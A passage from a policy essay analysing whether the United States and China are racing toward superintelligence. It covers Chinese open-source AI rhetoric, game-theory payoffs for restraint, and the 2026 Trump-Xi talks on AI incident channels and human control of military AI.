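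Chinese leaders talk mostly about sharing AI. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi Jinping used the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit to propose a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which would set rules and make AI a "public good". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he urged countries to use open-source AI and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

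These speeches are weak evidence about China's intentions. A country that is behind benefits when everyone shares, and a country that wants customers in developing countries has good reason to offer them cheap, open models. If China overtook the United States, its leaders might become less generous. Dawn also notes that Beijing has adopted DeepSeek's models to pursue "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign AI. A government could be serious about that aim without wanting superintelligence.

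The best evidence that China might win anyway is how closely its companies follow American ones. Tan takes the acceleration in both countries in 2024 and 2025 as a sign that they were racing despite warnings about catastrophe. But companies competing for customers would also have sped up, whatever their governments wanted. And if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American methods, an American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat too, even if its leaders didn't want that.

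On balance, China looks more like a determined follower than a country racing to superintelligence. That makes restraint safer for the United States than advocates of racing suggest, but not safe indefinitely. China has strong companies and many engineers, so it could start racing quickly if its leaders came to believe superintelligence was close, and outsiders might not find out for some time.

#### Talking a race into existence

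American companies often present China as a committed racer when they want something from their own government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI argued against rules on training AI with copyrighted material by saying the rules would damage America's prospects in the race. Executives also invoke the race to demand more work from their staff. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, pressed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he said were necessary to win the race to AGI.

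Such talk could cause a race between countries that would both prefer to avoid one. In version 4 of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, if each government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2.5 and racing is worth 2, so neither races. If a year of belligerent speeches lowers each government's estimate to 30%, without changing the technology or what either side wants, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing is worth 1.6, so they both race.

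Softer language alone would not prevent this, because governments also judge each other by their actions. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and China has reason to see this as an attempt to slow it down, whatever American officials call it. Still, officials who say a race is inevitable give up some of their ability to prevent it, since a rival has little reason to hold back if their country has announced that it won't.

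#### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The newspaper said this exchange was probably the leaders' next meeting.

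CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, perhaps two. He also opposed sharing much, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which a leader has the most to lose from letting its rival look closely, even if an inspection would reassure them both.

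The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit, and lasted about an hour. Its main result on AI concerned weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

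If both sides keep to this, it could make an accidental war less likely. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or how powerful its systems get, and Bessent's account includes no way of checking compliance. A general could also approve an AI's recommendation in a few seconds and still count as involved.

Other events that day pointed towards competition. The Daily Jagran reports that Trump told the summit AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of it. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's official account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said China's aim in the three summits was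 to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

Kuo may be right, but regular meetings also give the two governments chances to build trust, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, because early results could build trust. An agreement that let both governments verify how much computing power goes into the largest training runs would discourage racing more than another statement about human control, because each could then base its estimate of the other on evidence.

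Trump's claim about the American lead weakens the case for racing. If the United States is one or two years ahead, it could slow down and still have a good chance of winning. If that chance is 70%, as in the last row of the earlier table, racing would be worthwhile only if a Chinese victory were at least 0.91 times as bad as losing control of AI. If the lead is only six months, slowing down would reduce the chance of winning by more, so the threshold would be lower. An official who tells voters that America is far ahead and tells regulators that it can't risk slowing down is relying on two different estimates of its lead.
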